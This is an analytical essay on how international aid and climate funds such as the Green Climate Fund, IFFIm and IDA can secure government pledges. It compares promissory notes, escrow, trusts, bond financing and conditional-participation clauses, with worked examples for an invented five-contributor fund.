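The smaller American pledge broke no obligation and accounts for less than a quarter of the shortfall. If the United States had pledged $6 billion again, the total would have been $13.25 billion, still $4.75 billion below the target. The effect of the smaller pledge could be somewhat larger or smaller than this, because US law caps the American share of contributions to the Global Fund and so links what the country pays to what others give.

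The comparison with the Green Climate Fund suggests that political support at home matters. The Global Fund has had backers in both American parties since its early years, while the Green Climate Fund has long been a Republican target, as Schonhardt observed. The same administration reduced its pledge to the Global Fund by 23 per cent and cancelled all unpaid pledges to the Green Climate Fund. Two cases cannot show that party support caused the difference, and the administration also objected to climate spending. Congress still has to appropriate the $4.6 billion pledged to the Global Fund.

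### Judging a pledge before relying on it

A fund can learn much about a pledge by asking five questions about the contributor's domestic position. The table applies them to the two largest cancellations at the Green Climate Fund.

| Question | US pledge of $3bn, 2023 | UK contribution of £1.62bn, signed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute provide the money? | No | Only through annual budget votes |
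| Does any authority cover later years? | No | Only government plans, which ministers can revise |
| How much has the government obligated? | Apparently nothing | The whole sum, in a signed agreement |
| Do the main parties support it? | No | Yes, to the extent that one announced it and the other signed |
| What can the executive undo alone? | All of it | In practice, whatever it had not yet deposited |

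A law can set a spending goal without securing any money. A UK Act passed in 2015 requires the government to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but the government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. If the target is missed, the Act requires only that a minister explain why to Parliament, and it expressly provides that missing the target does not make the government's actions unlawful. A fund should look for a law that names an amount and authorises payment, preferably for every year of the pledge.

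Cross-party support makes a pledge more likely to survive an election, but, as in the British case, a government can support a fund's purpose and still cut its contribution when it wants the money for something else. The fund should ask whether the contribution has its own budget line or comes from a shared aid budget, because a cut to a shared budget can reduce the contribution even when nobody has argued against the fund.

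The executive's power to undo commitments alone probably matters most, because ministers can act much faster than a legislature. A week after the new administration took office, Rubio cancelled $4 billion. If the invented fund can get only annual votes from A, it should ask A to obligate each instalment as soon as the legislature approves it. It should also promise projects only the money that A has obligated or paid. The amount obligated or paid may be no more than the first $40 million on the day A's new government takes office.

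## Moving the money out of the contributor's control

When the United States cancelled its pledges to the Green Climate Fund in January 2025, it could not cancel the $2 billion it had already paid. A fund can guard against such cancellations by obtaining the money, or a strong claim to it, while the government that made the pledge is still in office. There are five main ways to do this, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

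| Device | Who holds the asset | Who can recall it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | The contributor, until each payment date | The contributor, by not paying | The fund carries nearly all the risk |
| Deposited promissory notes | The trustee holds the notes, but the contributor keeps the cash | The contributor, by refusing to honour the notes | The fund waits years for cash and earns no interest |
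| Escrow | An independent agent, usually a bank | Nobody acting alone | The contributor has to find the cash early |
| Prepayment into a trust or endowment | The trustee | Nobody, unless the trust's terms allow refunds | The contributor pays early and loses influence over the fund |
| Borrowing against future payments | The contributor keeps its cash, but the fund has already spent the investors' money | The contributor, by defaulting at the investors' expense | The fund pays interest |

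### Instalments

In the invented fund, A keeps each $40 million instalment until it is due, so the fund loses $160 million if A stops after the first. The simplest improvement is to make the early instalments larger. If A instead paid $80 million, $60 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the total would still be $200 million, but the fund would lose only $120 million if A stopped after the first payment.

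Paying sooner costs A money, because A could otherwise use the funds to earn interest or reduce debt. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, $38.5 million today grows to $40 million in a year, so a $40 million payment due in a year is worth $38.5 million now. The four later instalments are worth $37.0 million, $35.6 million, $34.2 million and $32.9 million. The present value of all five, meaning their total worth today, is about $178 million, compared with about $184 million for the front-loaded schedule. A would therefore give up about $6 million to reduce the fund's possible loss by $40 million.

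### Promissory notes

Under the Green Climate Fund's draft policy, a contributor can deposit promissory notes in a custody account instead of paying cash, if the Fund and its trustee agree. The Fund's indicative schedule for cashing the notes is 6.7 per cent of the contribution in the first year, 11.7 per cent in the second and 15.6 per cent in the third.

If A's $200 million followed this schedule, the fund would draw $13.4 million in the first year, $23.4 million in the second and $31.2 million in the third. It would then have $68 million in cash, compared with $120 million under equal instalments. Whether the other $132 million was safe would depend on what A had done at the start.

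| What A did at the start | What the fund has for the $132m | What A's new government has to do to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced the pledge | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signed an agreement | A claim to dated payments | Miss the dates, or negotiate a lower figure |
| Deposited notes for the full sum | Written promises to pay on demand | Refuse the trustee's demand |
| Prepaid the full sum | Cash in the trustee's account | Get the trustee to send it back |

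A note and a signed agreement may both create a debt, so the note's advantage is mostly practical. A's treasury has usually obtained authority to pay before it issues the note, and refusing to honour a note is more conspicuous than letting a payment date pass. The fund can also approve projects against notes it holds, so a default would hurt projects already under way. The Green Climate Fund would then pay its administrative costs and its partners' fees before it paid for projects.

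Notes protect only the amount for which the contributor has deposited them. Many contributors deposit them year by year, which leaves later deposits as exposed as ordinary instalments. The UK was able to halve its contribution in 2026 because it had not yet deposited notes for the rest. The invented fund should therefore ask A for notes covering all $200 million when A signs, even if the fund does not need the cash for years.

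Governments like notes because they cost nothing until the trustee asks for cash. Under the draft policy the notes bear no interest, so the fund loses value while it waits. If A pays $200 million over the full nine years of the indicative schedule, the payments are worth about $172 million today at a 4 per cent discount rate, counting the first as immediate. The notes are also "non-negotiable", meaning the trustee cannot sell them to an investor, so A's only creditor is a fund that will soon be asking A for another pledge.

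### The credit for paying early

The Green Climate Fund rewards contributors that pay sooner. During consultations on the current round, participants asked for shorter encashment periods, with incentives for countries that chose them, according to a record published by the Green Climate Fund. The Green Climate Fund's draft policy calculates the credit in three steps:

1. Work out the present value of the contribution under the standard schedule, using a discount rate of 1.49 per cent.
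2. Work out its present value under the contributor's faster schedule, at the same rate.
3. Add the difference to the amount of the contributor's pledge.

If A pays all $200 million in cash at the start, it earns a credit of about $11 million, because the standard schedule has a present value of about $189 million when discounted at 1.49 per cent. The Fund then records a pledge of $211 million. If A instead pays $40 million a year for five years, starting immediately, the credit is about $5 million. A table of pledges republished by Publicnow (2024) includes such credits for contributors that said they would pay early.

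The credit is notional, because it raises A's recorded contribution but gives A no money. It also understates what early payment costs many governments, because the Fund bases the 1.49 per cent on the return it expects on its own cash. If A borrows at 4 per cent, paying everything at once costs it about $28 million more in present value than following the standard schedule, and the credit reflects only $11 million of this. The credit is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry, although it might persuade a minister who wants to announce a larger contribution.

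### Escrow

With escrow, the contributor pays an independent agent, usually a bank, which releases the money to the fund when agreed conditions are met. A could pay its first $40 million directly and put the remaining $160 million in escrow, with instructions to release $40 million every March. A's new government could not stop these payments by leaving them out of its budget, because A would already have paid the money to the agent.

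How well this works depends on the instructions. If they let A cancel with 90 days' notice, the money is still largely under A's control. A release condition that A controls, such as a letter from its finance minister, is just as weak. The fund should insist on conditions that someone else can check, such as a date or an auditor's certificate, and require both A and the fund to consent to any change. The bank should also be outside A's territory, since a government can change the laws that apply to banks at home.

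A has to raise the full $160 million at the start. If it borrows at 4 per cent and the account earns 1.49 per cent, it loses about 2.5 per cent a year on whatever is still in the account, or about $10 million in total as the balance falls from $160 million to zero over four years. With the annual votes in the earlier example, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing, the fund would lose $36 million on average. Escrow is worth its cost in that case, but would not be if A were almost certain to pay anyway.

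### Trusts and endowments

Money paid into a trust legally belongs to a trustee, who must use it for the purposes in the trust's terms. The World Bank is the trustee for many international funds, including the Global Concessional Financing Facility, which supports countries that host refugees. The Bank must keep "separate records and ledger accounts" for contributions to the facility, according to its *GCFF Trustee Report* (2026). Separate accounts make it harder to confuse the money with the Bank's own or use it for something else.

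A contributor that changes its mind normally cannot reclaim its money, but a fund should check its terms for exceptions. Under the Green Climate Fund's draft policy, contributors may receive a share of whatever is left if the Fund closes. This is fair, but if a group of large contributors lost interest, it could give them a reason to vote for closure.

A can prepay with less than the full $200 million. If the trust earns 4 per cent, A can deposit $178 million today and the trustee can pay out $40 million at the end of each of the next five years. At the 1.49 per cent the Green Climate Fund expected to earn, A would have to deposit about $191 million.

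An endowment is a trust that spends only its investment returns and keeps the original sum. It is one of the few devices that deal with non-renewal, because the fund continues to receive income even if A never pledges again. But at a 4 per cent return, A's $200 million would produce only $8 million a year to spend, and less if the endowment had to keep some of its returns to match inflation. Producing $40 million a year would take $1 billion. An endowment therefore suits a fund's core staff, whose salaries it has to pay every year, better than large programmes.

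Some governments will hand over cash early only if they eventually get it back. The Green Climate Fund accepts loans as well as grants. One option is an interest-free loan repaid over 40 years, with no repayments for the first ten. The Fund values such a loan at about 42 per cent of a grant of the same size. If A lent $80 million of its $200 million, the loan would be worth the same as a grant of about $34 million, but the Fund could count the whole $80 million when deciding how much to promise to projects. The draft policy limits loans to 20 per cent of all contributions and requires lenders to add grants to cover costs and bad debts.

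### Selling bonds against future payments

A fund that cannot persuade governments to pay early can borrow from investors and use the governments' later payments to repay them. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity set up in 2006, does this for Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations that pays for vaccines in poor countries. IFFIm's *Global Debt Issuance Programme* (2025), a prospectus for investors, sets out how the arrangement works:

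1. A government signs a legally binding agreement to pay grants on fixed dates, in some cases over 20 years.
2. Gavi assigns the right to receive those grants to IFFIm.
3. The World Bank, which manages IFFIm's finances, calculates how much IFFIm can safely borrow against them.
4. IFFIm sells bonds to investors.
5. IFFIm gives the proceeds to Gavi, which spends them on immunisation.
6. As the grants arrive, IFFIm uses them to repay the bonds with interest.

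Eleven governments have promised about $9.7 billion in total, including $4.2 billion from the UK, according to Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026). By the end of 2025, IFFIm had raised close to $10 billion from bonds, including some sold to repay older ones, and had passed more than $6 billion to Gavi. It still owed $2.8 billion and held $1.5 billion in liquid assets. Five governments have since promised another $767 million and are completing the legal steps.

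Payments can fall due years after the agreement is signed. In June 2022 the UK signed an agreement to pay £461 million. Its first payment of £65 million is due on 15 October 2026, and the instalments then rise to £178 million in 2029. Under an ordinary contribution agreement, the fund would have to wait for future governments to pay, but IFFIm can borrow against the pledge from the start.

The arrangement turns A's five payments of $40 million into at most $178 million today, assuming that IFFIm borrows at 4 per cent. The other $22 million goes to investors as interest. The programme loses that money, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if spending early does more good. This may be true of vaccines, since a child who goes unvaccinated this year may catch the disease before the next instalment arrives.

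### The condition that reduces payments

The governments' promises do carry a condition. IFFIm has a fixed list of 71 countries that were eligible for Gavi's support, each with a percentage weight. Most count for 1 per cent, Vietnam for 3 per cent, and seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, for 5 per cent each. If the International Monetary Fund (IMF) declares one of them in "protracted arrears", meaning that it has long been behind on its debts to the IMF, every government's grant falls by that country's weight. The declaration must come at least 25 business days before the grant is due.

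If Pakistan were in protracted arrears, A's $40 million payment would fall by 5 per cent, to $38 million. Full payments would resume after Pakistan cleared its debt. The reduction applies because IFFIm's rules bar it from funding programmes for a country in such arrears, and it is larger for countries where IFFIm expected to spend more. In some newer agreements, Norway, Italy and Spain can choose to pay in full anyway.

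No country on the list has been in protracted arrears since Sudan cleared its debts in 2021. Contributors also have little reason to bring about the events that the condition depends on, so it is much less dangerous than a clause that lets a government reconsider its own budget. But because of the condition, IFFIm cannot safely borrow the full value of the grants.

### How much to borrow

IFFIm protects investors by limiting its gearing ratio, which is its debt minus its liquid assets, divided by the present value of the grants that governments still owe. At the end of 2025, the ratio was 61.5 per cent and the limit was 76.2 per cent, according to Fitch Ratings. IFFIm must also hold enough liquid assets to cover all debt payments for the next 12 months.

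Each government is responsible only for its own grants, so the others do not have to make up for one that stops. In the invented fund, the five contributors' payments, together $100 million a year, are worth about $445 million today at 4 per cent. At IFFIm's limit, the fund could borrow and spend about $339 million. If A stopped after the first payment, the fund would still owe about $253 million, but the remaining payments from the other four would be worth only $218 million, leaving investors about $35 million short. To repay investors in full if A stopped at that point, the fund would have to limit its initial borrowing to about 69 per cent of the value of the pledges.

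IFFIm appears better able to absorb a British default, even though the UK accounts for 46 per cent of its outstanding pledges. Based on Fitch Ratings' figures, the other governments' pledges total roughly $1.8 billion before discounting for time, compared with net debt of $1.3 billion. Some of those pledges are not final, and a British default could still leave IFFIm short of cash in a particular year.

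### Why default costs more when investors are involved

If a government stops paying into an ordinary aid fund, the people who lose are mostly in poor countries. They have little leverage over the donor, and their own governments may need its help with something else. They may not know which clinic or vaccine the missing money would have paid for.

Bondholders know exactly what IFFIm owes them and when. They can sell their bonds as soon as they doubt that a contributor will pay, which makes their doubt public. Many of the institutions that buy such bonds also lend to governments directly, so a finance minister has a reason to care what they think. Renegotiation is also harder, because Gavi might accept a smaller grant to keep a government's goodwill, but it cannot ask investors to accept less for the sake of that goodwill.

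Credit ratings add to the pressure to pay on time. Fitch Ratings rates IFFIm AA-, the same as the UK, and warns that late payments by important contributors could lower that rating. IFFIm's rules let it approve new programmes only if at least two of the three main agencies rate it AA or better, or if all the contributors agree to a lower standard. In August 2025 Standard & Poor's rated it AA and Moody's one step higher, while Fitch's rating was already below AA, so a single downgrade by Standard & Poor's could have stopped new programmes.

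This pressure has limits. Fitch Ratings points out that missing a grant payment to IFFIm would not count as a default on the government's own bonds. Investors also cannot sue the government, because their claim is only against IFFIm. If IFFIm runs out of assets, they bear the loss.

Domestic budget rules are another weak point. Spain's Council of Ministers has to approve Spain's grants every year, and Australia's parliament has to approve each of Australia's. IFFIm still considers these promises binding, but it is less certain about Canada's, because Canadian law makes every payment depend on an appropriation. If parliament did not appropriate the money, a Canadian court might decide that Canada owed nothing. The World Bank has adjusted its borrowing calculation to allow for this risk.

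The payment record is good so far. IFFIm describes its payment delays as administrative and not material. Fitch Ratings agrees that most lasted only days, but mentions a 2019 payment that arrived several months late. The UK offers the most useful comparison. It cut its aid budget and halved a signed contribution to the Green Climate Fund, yet planned to put another $409 million through IFFIm. This is what one would expect if the involvement of investors deters default. But the UK helped to found IFFIm, and vaccines may have more political support than climate projects, so the bonds may not be the main reason.

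### Paying only when someone delivers

Companies that invest money because of a pledge can play a similar role to bondholders. In an advance market commitment, contributors promise to help buy a product that manufacturers have not yet developed or built enough capacity to supply. In June 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to one for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the UK, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the foundation.

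Contributors pay the World Bank, either on a fixed schedule or when it asks. The Bank records what it receives as an asset with a matching liability, so it owes the money to the scheme. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, invites manufacturers to offer supplies, and those that take part sign a binding commitment to sell at a price poor countries can afford. The Bank then pays Gavi under the scheme's terms.

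The scheme depended on manufacturers trusting that the money would be there. The grant record in the Gates Foundation's *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (2009) gives the grant's purpose as creating "a reliable market" that would encourage companies to finish developing a vaccine and expand production. A contributor that withdrew after companies had built factories would damage this scheme and any later attempt to attract investment with a promise. Money already with the World Bank is well protected, but a contributor that pays on demand still holds whatever the Bank has not requested.

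The invented fund could use the same approach if it were buying something specific. A could pay its $200 million to a trustee, which would release the money as suppliers delivered. This would work poorly for a fund that pays for general research or staff, because delivery would be hard to define.

### Callable capital

Development banks use another kind of promise to support their borrowing. Each member government pays in part of its share of the bank's capital and agrees to provide the rest, known as callable capital, only if the bank needs it to meet its debts. Governments are willing to promise large amounts because they keep the money unless the bank calls for it.

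If A paid $40 million into the invented fund and made the other $160 million callable, the fund could spend only the $40 million directly. It might be able to borrow more because of A's promise, but it would need income to repay the loans, and a fund that gives grants may have none. Callable capital therefore suits a lender better than a grant-making fund. It could also burden A's future government with a demand for $160 million at once, probably in the middle of a financial crisis.

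The value of callable capital is hard to judge before anyone calls it. According to Retail Banker International's *New financing tools receive major funding boost*, the World Bank published a detailed report to help rating agencies assess what its callable capital is worth. A fund that wants to borrow against callable capital should first find out how much lenders will lend against it.

### Keeping oversight after the money has gone

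The main objection to prepayment is that contributors lose leverage over the fund. A fund that has to ask A for $40 million every year has a reason to control its costs and publish its results. Once it has all $200 million, A can complain but can no longer withhold money. Legislators may also dislike letting public money sit in an account for years while hospitals at home are short of funds. These are reasonable concerns, especially about a new fund with no track record.

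Contributors can keep much of this oversight if someone independent releases the money in stages. Fitch Ratings notes that IFFIm's own board approves each payment to Gavi and oversees the programmes it funds, although governments have already committed the money. In the invented fund, a trustee could hold A's $160 million and release $40 million each year, once an outside auditor confirmed that the fund had published its accounts and spent the previous instalment properly. The five governments would choose the auditor together, so A could not use the audit as an excuse to leave.

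The agreement also has to specify where the money goes if the fund fails its audit. If it returns to A, a government that regrets the pledge will gain from a failed audit and may try to cause one. The trustee could hold the instalment for a year while the fund corrected the problem, then give it to another organisation with the same purpose if the fund failed again. The fund would still have to perform well to get the money, but A would not gain from its failure.

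This does not restore everything A gives up. Even if the auditor does the job well, a government that no longer cares about the purpose cannot redirect the money to something else. Prepaying is meant to prevent that, so some conflict with a new government's wish to set its own priorities is unavoidable. For an untested fund, A could reasonably prepay two years and promise to issue notes for the rest once the first audit was complete. That would put $80 million beyond the reach of A's next government instead of $40 million.

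## Making one contribution depend on others

Prepayment protects the example fund against A's withdrawal, but B, C, D and E still have to decide whether to pay before they know what A will do. They can make their promises conditional, for example on enough other governments promising too. This makes signing easier because no government risks being the only one to pay, but it can also give each contributor a reason to stop paying when another stops.

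An agreement can set conditions at three points. In the formulas, *t*, *m* and *h* are rates that the contributors choose.

| Trigger | When it applies | Formula | In the invented fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Before anyone pays | The fund starts if signed pledges ≥ *t* × total pledges | At *t* = 70%, it needs $350m |
| Matching | At each payment | Payment = the smaller of the instalment and *m* × what others pay | At *m* = 25%, B pays $20m while the others pay $80m, but $10m if A stops |
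| Performance tranche | After work has begun | Payment = (1 − *h*) × instalment now, and *h* × instalment once the fund meets the condition | At *h* = 20%, A pays $32m now and $8m later |

### Thresholds before the start

In its first round, the Green Climate Fund could not promise money to projects until contributors had signed agreements for half of what they pledged at a November 2014 conference. The deadline was 30 April 2015, according to the UN text in Gender Climate Tracker's *Report of the Green Climate Fund to the Conference of the Parties*. The Fund passed the threshold in May, according to Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund*, and went ahead despite missing the deadline.

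For the current round, the Green Climate Fund's 2023 draft policy lowered the threshold to 25 per cent. The adopted figure may differ, since the board's discussions might have led to further revisions. When the round began in January 2024, contributors had signed for only about 30 per cent of the $12.8 billion pledged by then, according to Climate Funds Update (2024), so the Fund would probably have had to wait if the threshold had been 50 per cent.

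A high threshold for a treaty to take effect gives bargaining power to any country needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol (1997), which set emission limits for industrialised countries, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The others then could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which had produced about 17 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

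A threshold puts pressure only on contributors whose pledges are so large that their absence would stop the fund. In the invented fund, a contributor is decisive if the other pledges total less than the threshold. The last column assumes that each government has a 90 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Contributors the fund cannot start without | Chance that it starts |
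|---|---|---|
| 50% ($250m) | None | 97% |
| 70% ($350m) | A | 88% |
| 85% ($425m) | A and B | 79% |
| 90% ($450m) | A, B, C and D | 66% |
| 95% ($475m) | All five | 59% |

With a 70 per cent threshold, E can refuse to sign and still expect the fund to start. A 95 per cent threshold prevents this, but it also lets any one government stop the fund, including one that fails to sign because of an unrelated crisis at home. The higher threshold is worth that risk only if governments are much more likely to sign when they know their refusal would stop the fund. If this raised each government's chance of signing to 98 per cent, the fund would have about a 90 per cent chance of starting with all $500 million.

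### Why a refund helps

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only if enough others join. If too few sign, everyone keeps their money or gets it back. The table applies this to governments X and Y from the earlier example, each of which values $100 million of spending at $60 million. It shows X's net gain in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Both sign | Only X signs | Only Y signs | Neither signs |
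|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pledges, which signatories pay | +20 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Assurance contract that needs both signatures | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a $5m bonus if it fails | +20 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the assurance contract, X loses nothing by signing and cannot benefit from Y's payment without signing. But if X expects Y to refuse, X also gains nothing by signing, so both may refuse.

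The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises signatories a bonus if the contract fails because too few sign. X gains $20 million by signing if Y signs and $5 million if Y does not, so it should sign whether or not it expects Y to. If both governments reason this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser never pays the bonus.

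Someone still has to guarantee the bonus. The organiser may not know how much each government values the fund, and if it guesses wrong, it pays governments the bonus for a fund that never starts. A foundation might take that risk for a small fund, but a finance ministry would struggle to explain it to parliament.

### Whether the others would really stop

Threshold promises depend on a threat to do nothing if too few governments join. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, analysed when such threats are believable in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that a treaty relying only on its members' self-interest tends either to have few members or to achieve little more than they would have without it.

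Suppose ten governments can each pay $100 million, and every $100 million paid is worth $30 million to each of the ten. If four pay, each of them gets $120 million in benefits, a net gain of $20 million. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose $10 million by continuing, so they would stop, and the government that left would lose its $20 million gain. Each of the four therefore has reason to stay. A fifth government would gain $50 million by joining but already gets $120 million by staying out, so the agreement settles at four members.

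The governments could try to do better by requiring all ten to join. Each would then gain $200 million, and a government that refused would apparently get nothing. But if one refused, the other nine could still gain $170 million each by going ahead without it. A government that expects the others to drop the requirement can therefore refuse, expecting $270 million in benefits without contributing. A minimum participation clause works best when the remaining members would be better off stopping, or when they cannot easily rewrite the clause.

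Governments could also negotiate one common level of effort. In *Price Carbon: I Will If You Will* (2015), David MacKay and colleagues argued that climate negotiators should agree on a common carbon price instead of asking each country to choose its own target. For a fund, each government could name the percentage of its planned contribution that it would pay if every other government paid the same percentage of its own. The lowest percentage named would then apply to all.

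This changes the incentives of X and Y. X gets back 60 cents in benefits if it pays an extra dollar alone, but $1.20 if that dollar also commits Y to pay another. The drawback is that the least willing government sets the level. If A names 50 per cent and everyone else names 100, the invented fund gets $250 million, although the other four were ready to provide $300 million on their own.

### What happens in experiments

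Laboratory experiments suggest that refunds help less than the theory implies. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and colleagues gave each member of seven-person groups $5. If at least three members gave up their money, or five in some sessions, everyone in the group received $10. About half the participants contributed. When the researchers offered a refund if the group fell short, only about six in ten did. When they instead made everyone pay if the group succeeded, well over eight in ten contributed.

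The refund removed the risk of paying for nothing, but it left the temptation to let others pay, because most participants could hope that the group would reach the target without them. E is in the same position under a 70 per cent threshold.

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Manfred Milinski and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120, its members risked losing everything they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent, and none at 10 per cent. Groups that missed the target got no refund, so even those that fell slightly short had wasted their contributions.

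In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues used a similar game with a 50 per cent risk. In some groups they first made half the players poorer than the rest, and in some they let players announce how much they intended to pay.

| | No announcements | Non-binding announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
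| **Unequal players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Non-binding pledges seem to have helped most in unequal groups, which resemble real funds more closely. But the numbers are small, and the participants were students who had €40 for an hour and faced no elections or finance ministries between rounds. The experiments are better evidence about how to get a group started than about how to keep it together for five years.

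### Matching while payments run

A government can also tie the size of its payments to what others pay. Suppose X offers to add 50 cents for every dollar Y contributes. If Y pays its $100 million, X adds $50 million and Y gets $90 million in benefits. Y then loses $10 million by paying, compared with $40 million without X's offer. Y would gain from paying only if X added at least 67 cents per dollar.

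The United States long had a rule of this kind for the Global Fund. The U.S. Code's *Participation in the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* capped total American contributions at 33 per cent of contributions from all sources. The government therefore had to hold back any money above about 49 cents for every dollar from others. It had to release that money as soon as practicable after others paid more, but from 31 July each year it could spend whatever it still held back on its own health programmes, so other donors had an incentive to pay before that date.

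The Global Fund (2022) presented the limit as a "matching challenge" when President Joe Biden asked Congress for the first $2 billion of an intended $6 billion. But the limit is weaker than a true match, because it caps what the United States can pay without obliging it to pay anything.

The limit expired on 25 March 2025 and will not apply again unless Congress restores it in another law, according to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026) by the health-policy organisation KFF. The American pledge of $4.6 billion is about 36 per cent of the $12.68 billion in the current round. If Congress restored the limit and applied it to this round alone, the United States could contribute only about $4 billion alongside the other contributors' $8.08 billion. The actual effect could differ because the old limit covered contributions over many years.

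KFF also reports that the administration has not paid everything the United States pledged to the previous round, even though Congress provided the money. A government that offers to match others' contributions may still not pay after they contribute their share.

*The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement*, by the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight, argues that replacing the one-to-two match with one-to-four would raise less money overall. Each extra dollar from others would indeed bring in 25 cents from the United States instead of 50. Supporters of the change could reply that a given American contribution would require twice as much from everyone else. The outcome depends on whether the others can find the extra money, because if they cannot, the stricter ratio only cuts the American payment.

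A government that has made a matching pledge can also give less when other donors do. Under a one-to-two match, if other donors cut $200 million, the matching government can cut up to $100 million without breaking its pledge.

### Holding money back until the fund performs

The same American law made part of each contribution depend on how the Global Fund was run. From 2010 to March 2025, the government had to withhold 20 per cent of the money Congress provided until the Secretary of State certified that the Fund met conditions such as publishing reviews of its grants and keeping an independent inspector general. In 2024, when American funding was $1.65 billion, the amount withheld would have been about $330 million.

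Most of these conditions concerned things the Fund could do itself. That makes them fairer than a target such as fewer malaria deaths, which also depends on governments and the weather. Their weakness is that the contributor's own minister decided whether the Fund had met them. If A's agreement had a similar clause, A's new government could withhold $8 million a year, or $32 million over the remaining four years, by refusing to certify. An independent auditor would give A the same oversight without letting its government block payment this way.

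A performance tranche protects the contributor's money from a badly run fund, but it doesn't protect the fund if A withdraws. The fund should therefore accept one only if A will not sign without it, and should keep it small.

### IDA's pro rata rule

The International Development Association (IDA) has used both a threshold and a pro rata clause, which lets contributors withhold money in proportion to another's shortfall. Its sixth round was worth $12 billion over three years, and the United States was to provide $3.24 billion (27 per cent) of that, according to a 1980 World Bank document. A British minister told Parliament that the round could not take effect until Congress had authorised American participation and appropriated a first contribution (Hansard, 1981). The UK and some others paid early to keep IDA lending in the meantime.

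Congress approved the full sum in August 1981 but made it depend on yearly appropriations. The law set limits of $850 million for 1982 and $945 million for 1983, according to the U.S. Code's *Sixth replenishment; authorization of appropriations* (2019). Both were below the $1,080 million needed for an equal instalment.

Once the round had started, the pro rata clause applied. If a member providing more than 20 per cent of the money fell short, IDA could commit other members' contributions only in proportion to what that member had firmly committed, as the government explained in Hansard (1982). In the year to June 1982 the United States provided $700 million instead of $1,080 million, about 65 per cent of the full amount. According to Hansard, the other members waived the clause for the first instalment, which their early payments had covered, but not for the second.

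The American shortfall of $380 million was less than a tenth of the year's $4 billion, but a 35 per cent cut to the whole $4 billion comes to about $1.4 billion. This is close to the drop in IDA's lending, from $4.1 billion to $2.6 billion, that Lord Brockway described in a parliamentary question in Hansard. Other factors may have contributed, but the clause seems to have turned one government's modest delay into a cut almost four times as large.

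The UK had already deposited promissory notes worth £370 million for the first two years, but the clause stopped IDA from committing the full amount. An MP asked the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, to seek money from other finance ministers to restore IDA's lending. Howe refused and, according to Hansard, pointed out that the agreement required donors' contributions to "move in step".

The clause did not make the United States pay on time either. The American government spread its contribution over at least four years instead of three, and the UK prepared an extra contribution to help fill the gap in the year from July 1983, as Treasury papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show. Barrett's analysis would predict this, since the remaining members preferred a working fund to carrying out their threat in full. Meanwhile, the poorest countries, which had no vote in Congress, bore the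 cost.

Donors' insistence on fixed shares also reduced the next round. The United States offered $750 million a year, or $2.25 billion over three years, and no more than 25 per cent of the total. According to a World Bank transcript, every other donor was willing to support a $12 billion round, but they did not want the American share to fall too low. The American offer was 25 per cent of $9 billion, so the others held back $3 billion they had been willing to consider.

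### How one withdrawal spreads

Suppose A drops out of the hypothetical fund before it starts, leaving $300 million, or 60 per cent of the original pledges. With a 50 per cent threshold, the fund would still start with $300 million, but with a 70 per cent threshold it would not start and the other four contributors would keep their money.

If the agreement also has a pro rata clause, the other four may cut their contributions by 40 per cent, the share the fund has lost. B then pays $60 million, C and D $45 million each, and E $30 million, a total of $180 million. A's decision has removed $200 million directly, and the clause another $120 million. The fund is now below its 50 per cent threshold of $250 million, so it has to stop after all if the threshold still applies.

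The fund shrinks further if the clause treats these cuts as a new shortfall. The fund now has 36 per cent of its original pledges, so the four cut their payments to 36 per cent of $300 million, or $108 million. The next calculation cuts their payments to $65 million, and the total keeps shrinking towards zero. The agreement therefore has to specify that only A's failure counts as a shortfall and that the cut is calculated only once.

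Individual conditions can have the same effect without a pro rata clause. Suppose each government sets its own minimum for what the others must promise in total:

| Contributor | Pledge | Minimum from the others | Promised by the others with A | Promised when its turn comes after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $100m | $300m | $400m | $200m, so B leaves |
| C | $75m | $200m | $425m | $125m, so C leaves |
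| D | $75m | $150m | $425m | $50m, so D leaves |
| E | $50m | $100m | $450m | Nothing, so E leaves |

While A is in the fund, every condition is met with at least $100 million to spare. After A leaves, everyone else leaves too. If B's condition had been $200 million instead of $300 million, B and the other three would have stayed, and the fund would have kept $300 million. A fund should therefore collect all the conditions before anyone signs and test what happens if each large contributor leaves.

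If A leaves after the first instalment, the fund already has $100 million, and the other four are due to pay $60 million a year for four more years. The result depends on how the agreement links their payments to A's:

| Rule for the other four | What they pay over four years | Fund's total receipts |
|---|---|---|
| No link | $240m | $340m |
| Cut of no more than 10% | $216m | $316m |
| Cut equal to A's 40% share of the fund | $144m | $244m |
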